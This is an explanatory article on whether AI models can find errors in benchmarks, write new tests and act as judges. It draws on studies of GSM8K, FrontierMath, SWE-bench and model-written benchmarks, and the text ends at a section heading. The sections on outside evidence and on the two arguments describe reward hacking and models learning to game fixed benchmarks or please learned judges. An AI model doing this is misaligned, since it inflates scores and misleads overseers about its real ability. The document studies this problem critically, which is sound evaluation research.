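# Can AI models design better validation tests than humans, and can their evaluations be trusted?

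## What it means for an AI model to improve its own tests

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For most of the field's history, people wrote both the tasks and the answer key. Developers now also use models to look for mistakes in human answer keys, write new questions, check proofs and factual claims, and grade other models' output. Researchers disagree about whether tests made this way can be better than tests people design, and about how far to trust a system that helps define its own success.

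GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems that many developers have used as a benchmark. One problem asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The answer key gives 150, so a model that correctly answers 240 is marked wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced the error to the worked solution behind the key, which in effect gives one of the neighbours a single apple a day. A multiple-choice version of the test inherited the error and does not include 240 as an option.

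Simple multiplication settles that dispute, but a second GSM8K problem is harder to resolve. James hires a carriage for four hours, one of them free. The first paid hour costs 15 dollars and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The answer key gives 75 dollars (15 + 30 + 30), but about four in five models, including every leading reasoning model, answer 105 (15 + 30 + 60). Land and Bikel think the models' reading is the more natural English, but they class the question as ambiguous and do not call the key wrong.

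Models may sometimes be wrong when they disagree with an answer key. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions written by subject experts. On six of the 165 questions that Land and Bikel analysed, the stronger models tended to choose the same answer, which differed from the key. This pattern is equally consistent with an error in the key and with a wrong option so plausible that only capable models choose it. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to tell which was the case and assumed that the key was right, so the six cases remain unresolved.

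### Evaluators and what people check them against

An *evaluator* is anything that gives a piece of work a verdict or score, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a model or a person. A *formal checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. A *judge* is a language model that grades work, and it can be wrong. Many papers call a judge a "verifier", but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses that word only for evaluators that are guaranteed to be sound.

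Researchers measure how good an evaluator is by comparing its verdicts with *reference labels*, the verdicts they treat as correct. This is called *meta-evaluation*. The number 150 was an incorrect reference label, so a meta-evaluation that relied on it would have penalised any judge that did the sum correctly.

A *closed loop* is a process in which a system produces, judges and adopts its own changes with no outside evidence. Chen and colleagues define the term slightly differently, calling a loop closed when no human reviews the changes. A program that rewrites itself and keeps whatever a proof checker accepts would be closed by their definition but open by the first, stricter definition, because the checker supplies evidence that the program does not control. Almost all the work in their survey keeps a human somewhere in the process, usually to audit outcomes.

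### When a judge disagrees with its reference labels

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives three possible causes for a disagreement between an LLM judge and a human label. The label may be wrong, in which case the human rater needs correcting; the grading instructions may be unclear and need rewriting; or the judge may be wrong and need improving. The disagreement alone does not show which of these applies.

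A large panel of models can narrow the search. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions and fitted a curve from educational testing to each question:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance that a model's answer matches the key. θ is the model's general ability, b the difficulty of the question, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c the chance of matching the key by guessing. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key, which should be near 1 for a sound question. Land and Bikel fitted every question once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compared how well the two versions described the answers. If the version with d at 0 fits better, more able models match the key less often, and the question is worth rechecking.

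Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those that weren't ambiguous had a wrong key. But that figure relies mostly on GPT-5.4, which classified each key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. A bias shared by all strong models would distort the judgments of both the panel and GPT-5.4. Land and Bikel also checked the higher-scoring items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key when the question was ambiguous. They describe their output as "a review queue and not a relabeling".

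Someone then has to review the flagged labels. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark in which a system picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. A panel of models selected the suspicious labels but had no vote on the outcome. Three lexicographers reviewed the labels independently, and a two-of-three rule, fixed beforehand, decided each case. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items. Philippov and colleagues write that before the review, a model marked wrong on a mislabelled item was "penalized for being right". On the hard items, the lexicographers' agreement reached 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose when Philippov and colleagues merged the dictionary's finest distinctions, so some of the disagreement came from the list of senses, and relabelling could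 not have removed it.

When AI judges contradict a benchmark's label, human reviewers do not always agree with the judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. Within a 990-item subset, a member of the team re-decided every item on which either judge had contradicted the label, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. On HaluEval, which tests whether a judge can tell if a passage supports a short answer, both judges contradicted the label on 26 items, and the reviewer's decision matched theirs on 24. On JudgeBench, which pairs a right and a wrong answer to a difficult question in fields such as mathematics and coding, both judges contradicted the label on 15 items. The reviewer's decision matched the judges on one of these and the label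 on four, and the other ten had no clear answer. Agreement between two strong judges was therefore good evidence of a wrong label on HaluEval but poor evidence of one on JudgeBench.

Correcting labels can also reverse a ranking. On 240 HaluEval answers, JEV led GPT-6 by 87.5% to 86.7% under the original labels, but trailed it by 95.8% to 98.3% after human decisions replaced them. Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these numbers. A language model replaced the planned second human annotator, and where its decisions differed from the first annotator's, one of the paper's authors chose between them.

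Other relabelling efforts give the models more influence over the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two human adjudicators could see the models' answers when they discussed disputed items. If they could not agree, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models under test. An answer that both models gave therefore needed only one more vote to be labelled correct.

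Reviewing only the records where model and annotator disagree introduces a less obvious bias, because it can raise a model's score but never lower it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a check of 46 such records where many apparent model errors turned out to be annotator errors. Counting those in the models' favour would put GPT-4o at 91% accuracy. The paper rejects that conclusion as premature, because nobody had examined the records where model and annotator agreed and both might be wrong. Li and colleagues, by contrast, included 20 undisputed items as a control. The human decision matched the label on 18 and was inconclusive on the other two, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

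### Reliability and validity

An evaluator is *reliable* if it gives the same verdict each time, and *valid* to the degree that it measures what people say it measures. JEV changed none of its decisions when Li and colleagues repeated 96 requests, but it changed four of 48 when they reworded the instructions. It also picked the wrong answer in about a fifth of the JudgeBench pairs, and repeating a question to such a judge mostly reproduces its mistakes.

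Psychologists developed the idea of validity for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models and splits it into questions about a test's design, such as whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and only with those. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes annotator error and contamination (the leak of test questions into training data) among the threats to reliability, and adds that a reliable benchmark is only a means to estimating what a model can do. Correcting an answer key from 150 to 240 makes an arithmetic score more accurate, but doesn't establish whether the score measures mathematical reasoning.

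### Four separate achievements

Talk of AI "improving its own tests" runs together four things, and success at one of them is weak evidence for the others.

*Finding errors in a human test* is the most modest form of improvement. The test already exists, and a person can often check each error the model reports separately, without trusting the model.

*Writing new tests* requires more work, because the author must supply correct answers as well as questions that separate good work from bad. Automatic construction has a poor record. Mechanical labelling rules were the most common source of bad labels in the items that Land and Bikel inspected. In one case, the reference answer to a request for Shakespeare Programming Language code was written in Brainfuck, a different language. The procedure had generated that answer, damaged a copy of it, and labelled the original good and the copy bad.

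*Training a more accurate judge* depends on meta-evaluation, and therefore on the quality of the reference labels. A judge that becomes more accurate than its labels is marked wrong where it correctly disagrees with them, as happened to both judges on HaluEval. Without new evidence, its developers cannot tell these disagreements from ordinary errors. When each judge also helps to produce the next, the process is recursive self-improvement of evaluation.

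*Choosing what should be tested at all* is a different kind of problem because it has no answer key. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop that the university's institute for human-centred AI held on the subject. Researchers walked to different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. Their positions showed almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or whether such systems have it as a core property. One organiser, the information scientist Angelina Wang, said that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well "but not underlying traits and capabilities", an objection that correcting every label in existing benchmarks would not address.

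### How strong the outside evidence is

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a system can improve against, from strongest to weakest:

1. Formal checkers. These are sound by construction, so a system can work against one indefinitely without having a false proof accepted.
2. Execution feedback, which means running the code, the tests or the benchmark and looking at the result. Passing the tests does not establish that the program is correct, and systems eventually learn to game any fixed benchmark.
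3. Learned judges. Their own competence limits them, and a system in training can learn to please them.
4. A model's own confidence, together with related signals such as agreement among its repeated answers. These cost least and are the easiest to game.

The checks further down are less reliable but apply to more tasks. A model can attach a confidence level to anything, including an essay, whose quality a proof checker can't assess.

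Measurements by Li and colleagues give some idea of the lower two levels. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 when a judge could read the verdict directly from the text. On logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer, JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 scored 95.9%. JEV's confidence was informative on the main benchmarks. It was right 97.8% of the time when it gave its verdict a probability of 1, and 55.1% of the time when the probability was below 0.6. But it was overconfident on general prose with no source text to check against, where it matched human labels only 53.5% of the time at an average confidence of 0.91.

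Chen and colleagues' main claim about the ranking is that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the signal is strongest. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that evolve programs under an automatic scorer and have produced new mathematical results and faster code, sit at the top two levels. At the bottom, the survey cites the Mirror Loop study, in which models criticised their own output for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and a single verification step at the third round raised it again, though this measures how much the output changed and is little evidence that it was correct.

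Chen and colleagues call the claim a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law", and the caution is warranted because they did not run the same task under all four signals. Tasks that allow a formal checker also tend to have exact goals and unlimited practice material, which could account for some of the success. The ranking also does not help with choosing a target, since it only orders signals for a target that has already been chosen.

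### The two arguments

The case for machine evaluation starts with the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding two large prime factors of a number may take years, but multiplying them together to check takes a moment. Machines can also check far more than people can. JEV costs about 4 cents per thousand judgments and GPT-6 about 12 dollars, while Land and Bikel considered a full human review of some 20,000 items impractical. A more capable designer may also notice what a less capable one missed. The people who wrote the apple problem missed its wrong answer key, and later benchmark builders copied it. On this view, human tests are fallible, and a model improves testing when it finds their faults or builds tests hard enough to separate systems that human tests no longer can.

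The first objection to letting a model improve its own tests is that its checks also need checking, and if another model does that, it must be checked too. Logicians have proved related limits on what a formal system can prove about itself. Adding more models helps less than it seems to if they have *correlated errors*, meaning that evaluators tend to make mistakes on the same items as each other or as the model they grade. The danger is greatest when one model both produces the answers and grades them, because training then rewards the errors it is most confident about. *Reward hacking*, which means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure, makes this worse over time. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that as a system optimises against a learned judge, true quality rises and then falls. Finally, a loop can be stable, free of gaming and well supplied with outside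 evidence, and still pursue a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in", and argue that detecting it requires judging the loop by criteria other than its own.

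## AI reviews of two human-made benchmarks

In 2026 two organisations used AI models to help check well-known benchmarks for errors. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, reviewed FrontierMath, its collection of advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. People had written the mathematics problems and the code and tests behind the programming tasks. In both reviews, models flagged likely faults, which people then checked.

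### How experts built FrontierMath

In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a benchmark of hundreds of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on the blog of the consultancy Digital Applied, more than 60 mathematicians took part, and each Tier 4 problem took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks of research to create.

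A model taking the test can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, regardless of the reasoning. Digital Applied explains that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right because the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects.

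That design makes guessing ineffective, but it also hides mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the true answer is −1,234,567 but the key omits the minus sign. Every model that solves the problem is marked wrong, and almost no model will match the key by luck, so the scores look the same as those for a problem that is too hard for any model.

Epoch AI knew from the start that some FrontierMath problems were faulty. Its October 2025 article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, gives the original estimate as 7%, counting problems with a fatally ambiguous statement or a fault in the answer key or answer-checking script. The article estimated that the models of the time could solve at most about 70% of the problems, even with repeated attempts. Eight months later, Epoch AI had found errors in more than 40% of the problems, so some of the remaining 30% were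 probably out of reach because of faults in the test rather than the difficulty of the mathematics.

### The June 2026 revision

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after "a thorough human review". It released the corrected version on 12 June.

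| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Corrected or removed, as a share of the original | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch AI's headline figure of 42% corresponds to 147 faulty problems out of 350. The research-level problems (Tier 4) had a slightly lower error rate than the rest, but the faulty ones were much harder to fix. Epoch AI dropped 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1 to 3.

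The new figure is six times the original estimate. Any difference in what the two figures count is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the 7% already covered ambiguous statements, wrong answer keys and faulty scripts, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors behind the 42% as "small but critical". More likely, expert vetting missed most of the mistakes. The problems took specialists hours or days to solve, and a reviewer needed about as much work to confirm an answer independently.

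It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the models. The May notice does not name them or describe what they did, and the changelog for the new version lists only the numbers of problems corrected and removed. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a newsletter commentary by abvx, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped to find many of the errors, which it describes as lost signs, off-by-one answers, and correct mathematics copied wrongly into the checking code. The commentary gives no source for these claims, though such slips would produce both small and critical errors.

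The May flags covered about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 147. Even if every May flag was right, human reviewers or further passes by the models found about 30 more faulty problems in the following month. Epoch AI did not report how many of the May flags the human review rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the models flagged problems that had no fault.

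### What the corrections did to the scores

Epoch AI reported that models ranked in a similar order on the corrected test but scored higher "across the board". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. It was a new model, so its results do not show how much the corrections raised scores.

Digital Applied compared GPT-5.5's scores on the old and new versions of Tier 4, using figures from several secondary sources. The model scored about 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. Digital Applied attributes most of the rise to the removal of errors that had caused right answers to be marked wrong. It also cautions that the figures come from different occasions and that the later one has a margin of error of plus or minus about seven points.

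Epoch AI scores models only on the problems it has not published. The old Tier 4 had 48 of these, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so a score of 35.4% means 17 solved problems. The new Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems, so the corrections could have turned at most 12 failures into successes. That would raise the score to 29 out of 41, or 71%, slightly less than the reported score.

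The corrections can therefore account for the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 solved all 12 corrected problems and none of the seven that Epoch AI removed. It would then have solved 17 of the 29 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, or 59%. Such a large gap between the corrected and unchanged problems would be unlikely if errors were scattered at random. Part of the rise may come from a different run or different settings. The review may also have been better at finding errors in problems that models could already solve.

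### Could the review have favoured the models?

If the FrontierMath review rechecked only the problems on which models disagreed with the key, it had the same one-sided bias as the check in the argument classification study. It would also have found errors mainly in problems that models are good at, because when a problem is too hard for every model, their wrong answers will probably differ and give no sign that the key is wrong. Even if every correction were right, the new scores could still overstate the models' ability, because the remaining errors would mostly be in problems the models cannot solve or where a wrong key matches their answers.

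A reviewer is less likely to be misled in mathematics than in argument classification, because they can check a disputed derivation. Ambiguous wording is riskier, because a reviewer who has just read a fluent solution may adopt the model's reading of the question without noticing another possible one. This could easily happen with the question about the price of James's carriage.

Any of this may have happened at FrontierMath, depending on how the models flagged problems, but Epoch AI has said only that the review was AI-assisted. A model can look for errors without solving the problem first. It can read the author's solution line by line, or compare it with the checking script, which would reveal a formula miscopied into code. These flags would depend less on which problems the models could solve.

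The stable rankings do little to show whether the AI reviews introduced bias, because a bias in favour of models in general would raise all their scores together and leave their order unchanged. A bias towards the reviewing model would be easier to see, but if GPT-5.5 did help with the review, its family gained no obvious advantage. Digital Applied cites a secondary leaderboard on which GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 are level on Tiers 1 to 3, with Fable 5 about ten points ahead on Tier 4.

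OpenAI's connection with the benchmark raises a separate suspicion that its models have memorised the answers. The company commissioned and owns the original 300 problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges, and it can see the statements and solutions of all but a held-out set of 50. A model that had memorised the answer key would have memorised its mistakes too, and would have lost points when Epoch AI corrected them. The reported rise in scores across the board therefore counts a little against memorisation. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI also counts a little against it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the accessible problems than on the held-out ones in Tiers 1 to 3 (52% against 42%) and worse in Tier 4 (25% against 55%), but neither difference was statistically significant.

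Checking a random sample of problems on which the models agreed with the key would directly estimate how many errors a review prompted by disagreements misses. The reviewers would need to solve those problems without seeing the key's answer or the models'. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer benchmark that avoids answer keys by asking for proofs that a program can check.

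### SWE-bench Verified and the limits of a human audit

Programming benchmarks grade a model's work by running tests rather than comparing it with an answer key. The model receives a description of a fault or missing feature in a piece of software and has to change the code. It succeeds only if the changed program passes every test in a suite that the model cannot see. The suite can wrongly reject code that does what the description asked, or accept code that does not.

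SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a problem a user reported with a developer's fix. Some tests check that a proposed fix works, and others check that it breaks nothing else. Many of the tasks turned out to be unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For a time, AI developers routinely reported scores on it when they released a model.

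By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed every issue they raised. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

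The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the description didn't mention. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developer who wrote the original fix happened to choose. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails before the tests can run on its code. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. One developer had fixed three faults in the mathematics library SymPy with a single change, and the description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

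OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models already scored 81%. Progress therefore seemed to slow partly because faulty tasks limited the possible score. The real share of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and any tasks with overly lenient tests would have been among those.

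GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to see how much of the original fix they could recall. One judge model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Anyone can check these findings without trusting the judges by comparing the models' output with the original code.

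OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, mainly because it had found much less evidence that models had seen the answers to SWE-Bench Pro. Its check for leaked answers could not show whether the tests were fair.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. Scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a three-stage audit in which models did much of the searching.

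An automated filter first read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks, or 39% of the total, as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, investigated each flagged task. An agent is a model that can act as well as write, and these agents could open the project's files, run the tests and look at how earlier attempts had failed. Access to the project let them check whether a vague task description was still fair, since a programmer can often work out the missing details from the conventions in nearby code. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final judgment that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken.

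In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. OpenAI trained them on the purpose of the benchmark, the categories of fault and the difficult borderline cases. Each engineer formed a view from the task description, the tests and the original developer's fix before they could consult the pipeline's analysis. They then assigned a category and a severity. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

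OpenAI estimated from the two counts that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The tasks had four main kinds of fault. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

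### How closely the engineers and the agents agreed

OpenAI reports that the engineers and the pipeline chose overlapping categories of fault in 74% of cases. If the pipeline labeled a task as having overly strict tests, for example, the engineers' judgment matched if they had also chosen that category. The figure does not measure agreement about which tasks were broken. The engineers gave a task several labels more often than the pipeline did, which made a match easier in some cases and the comparison less clear overall.

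OpenAI does not say how many tasks both reviews called broken, but the number must be between 163 and 200, because the agents and the researcher marked 200 of the 286 tasks as broken and the engineers marked 249. If the engineers were right, between 82% and 100% of the tasks that the agents and the researcher marked were broken, and they caught between 65% and 80% of the broken tasks in the pool. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, which makes a high rate of false alarms unlikely.

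These percentages look impressive partly because the engineers judged 87% of the tasks flagged by the filter to be broken. Someone who picked 200 of the 286 flagged tasks at random and called them all broken would have agreed with the engineers on about 174. Recognising the sound tasks is a harder test of the agents, but the pool contained few of them.

The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the pipeline chose it in 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI attributes the gap to the pipeline labelling conservatively and missing faults that overlapped with others. The pipeline may also have missed some low-coverage tests because it worked from records of failed attempts. An overly strict test leaves plenty of evidence in those records, because good solutions keep failing on the same line. A low-coverage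 test causes no failures, so a reviewer has to imagine a wrong solution that would pass, without any clue from the records.

Fixing a test that is too strict raises models' scores, while fixing one that is too lenient lowers them. A review that finds overly strict tests more easily than lenient ones will therefore raise scores on balance, even if nobody intends it to. The FrontierMath review may also have been biased toward raising scores, though for a different reason.

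Lenient tests and leaked answers may also explain how the leading model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which no model could have done if about 30% of the tasks were impossible. That score means passing 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix or submitted an incomplete solution that the tests failed to catch. Passing such a task is weak evidence of programming skill, and removing the broken tasks could raise or lower the score.

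### What the audit did not examine

Both reviews started from the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged and did not look at the other 445, so OpenAI's figures leave out any faults that the filter missed. If one in ten of the unflagged tasks were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to 40% of the benchmark. Five engineers could have checked a sample of these tasks with modest effort, much as Li and colleagues included undisputed items as a control. The missed faults are most likely to be lenient tests, for the same reason that the agents reported few of them.

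The engineers were also not fully independent of the models. They formed their first view alone but could read the pipeline's analysis before recording a label, which may have influenced some of them towards its conclusions. They marked 49 more tasks as broken than the other review did, so they did not just defer to the analysis. Comparing their first impressions with their final labels would show how much it influenced them, but OpenAI reports only the final labels.

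Even perfect tests only check whether code does what someone expected. They do not show whether another developer could understand the change, whether it suits the rest of the project or whether the maintainers would accept it. OpenAI notes that the original reports and fixes came from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and that the tests served to confirm one particular change. A benchmark omits those exchanges and uses the tests as a complete statement of what was wanted. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI instead had experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, which it admits takes a lot of resources.

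### Finding faults and designing tests

The two reviews are good evidence that models can help find errors that human experts have missed. Experts had vetted FrontierMath, but its known error rate still rose sixfold after an AI-assisted review. The human audit of SWE-bench Verified needed at least six engineers for each of 138 tasks, after three engineers per task had missed the faults. The SWE-Bench Pro filter screened 731 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed most of what it flagged. OpenAI concludes that models can now find problems that used to be too expensive to look for on this scale.

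The evidence that models could have done this without people is much weaker. A researcher made the final decision in the agent review of SWE-Bench Pro, and the engineers working alongside still found more faults. Epoch AI waited for its human review before publishing corrected scores. Neither organisation reported what would have happened if it had accepted the models' flags without human review.

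Designing a test is also a different job from checking one. The same requirement appears in a benchmark item's problem, its author's solution, and its answer key or tests, so a reviewer can find many errors by comparing these. Someone writing a new item has nothing to compare it with and must decide what is worth asking before there is a solution to check. People had made those decisions for both benchmarks, and neither review examined whether the problems measured mathematical or programming ability well. After an audit in which agents did much of the work, OpenAI called for experienced software developers to create the next generation of coding benchmarks.

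## Models that write new tests

Language models can now produce benchmark tasks quickly and cheaply. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) gave AI agents plain-language descriptions of four kinds of programming benchmark, such as repairing faulty programs or reproducing reported bugs, and asked for 50 tasks of each kind. The agents built 198 of the 200, at an average of 36 minutes and 79 cents each. Bouzenia and Pradel warn that a task can run correctly and still not be a valid test, so someone has to check.

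Developers want new tests because models keep getting too good for the old ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that tests made of easily graded written questions that experts can answer in a few hours are obsolete. The replacements it proposes, such as tasks with images or with answers that are hard to grade, take more time and money to build. Models would save much of that time and money if they could write good tests themselves.

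### What a new test needs

A new test must have correct answers, separate better models from worse ones, and measure an ability that someone cares about. A model can write a test that meets the first two requirements but not the third.

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had models write short Python programs and predict what one another's programs would print. One program takes the word "hello", converts each letter to its numeric code and adds up the positions of the letters whose code is above 108. It prints 4, because only the final "o" qualifies and Python counts positions from zero. Running the program confirms the answer, and harder puzzles of this kind distinguish well between models. But a model that can run Python solves them all trivially, as Gould and colleagues acknowledge, so it is unclear how a high score relates to the model's usefulness.

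Which model comes first can depend on which ability is tested. DeepSWE, a programming benchmark from 2026, uses rewritten tasks that models cannot have memorised, while FrontierCode tests whether a project could accept the model's code. According to Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Cambridge, DeepSWE favours OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and FrontierCode favours Anthropic's Claude. Both results may be correct, so a developer choosing between the models has to decide which kind of success matters more.

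### BenchBench

In May 2026 the writer Rohit Krishnan had models write benchmarks for one another, an experiment he describes in *Introducing BenchBench* in his newsletter, Strange Loop Canon. Each model first read a report on existing benchmarks. It then had to invent one that the leading models would fail but that a model could still solve in practice, which ruled out famous unsolved problems. If its attempt fell short, the model received feedback on what had gone wrong and tried again in further rounds.

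A creator succeeded if its benchmark was useful and the other models struggled with it, and failed if they solved the tasks easily or the tasks had no workable solution. Krishnan gives no formula for the score and does not say how many tasks the models wrote.

Only GPT-5.2 succeeded. Its benchmark, Reimbursement Forensics, consists of packets of travel-expense records that include voided receipts and duplicates. The solver has to work out the reimbursable total in cents.

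The models that were best at solving benchmarks were not the best at creating them. GPT-5.4 did best on the other models' benchmarks, but its own tasks about policy and governance often turned into tidy checklists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote elegant contest problems that the other models solved easily. Gemini 3.5 Flash was worse than Opus 4.6 at solving benchmarks but better at creating them.

Krishnan also noticed that all the models tended to write "bureaucratic forensics" tasks, in which the solver has to extract the right answer from messy office records. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about freight and tariffs, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most inventive creator, had solvers reconcile the charges on a lease. Krishnan thinks this focus suits companies that hope to automate ordinary work. The instructions may also explain the focus, since a model asked for a difficult task with one checkable answer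 can start from simple arithmetic and keep adding exceptions. Benchmarks written this way would neglect abilities that don't involve paperwork.

This is thin evidence about who writes good tests. Krishnan names six models, only one of which succeeded, and says the project is in its "early innings". He doesn't report an independent check of the answer keys, and a wrong key could make a task look hard, as with FrontierMath. He counts it in BenchBench's favour that its results don't closely follow those of other benchmarks. That could mean BenchBench measures something new, but random noise would have the same effect.

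In a larger academic project, also called *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). A panel of at least ten models answered them. Skill at writing questions correlated only moderately with skill at answering them, with a rank correlation of 0.37 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). This is consistent with Krishnan's result, but at most eight models both wrote and answered questions, so the true relationship could be much stronger or weaker.

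Zheng and colleagues also measured how well each question separated strong models from weak ones, by correlating success on it with success on the other questions. GPT-5-mini's questions separated models best, and only 3.5% of them failed the project's quality checks. Qwen3-Next's questions were worst on both measures, with 14.1% failing. They infer that many tests look hard because their questions are faulty or ambiguous. That is plausible, but the overall correlation of −0.62 is based on six question writers and could easily be due to chance.

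Two people then checked a sample of 150 questions. Both gave complete ratings for 146, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of those. They agreed on 97.3% of the questions, but only because they passed nearly all of them. The agreement rate implies that both raters flagged only one of the five. They agreed barely more often than chance when rating the correctness of the answer keys. The low rate of fatal flaws is therefore weak evidence that the questions were sound.

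People linked the new questions to the ability being tested. Zheng and colleagues extracted topics and typical terms from four existing benchmarks, gave them to the models as a guide, and set quotas for difficulty and format. They acknowledge that the new questions inherit the gaps and biases of the old benchmarks. *ArenaBencher* (2025) also depends on an existing benchmark. It prompts a model to write new versions of a question that test the same ability at a similar difficulty, and to explain why they do. That explanation is the model's opinion, and cannot by itself establish that the new versions test the same ability.

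### SKATE and questions that code can check

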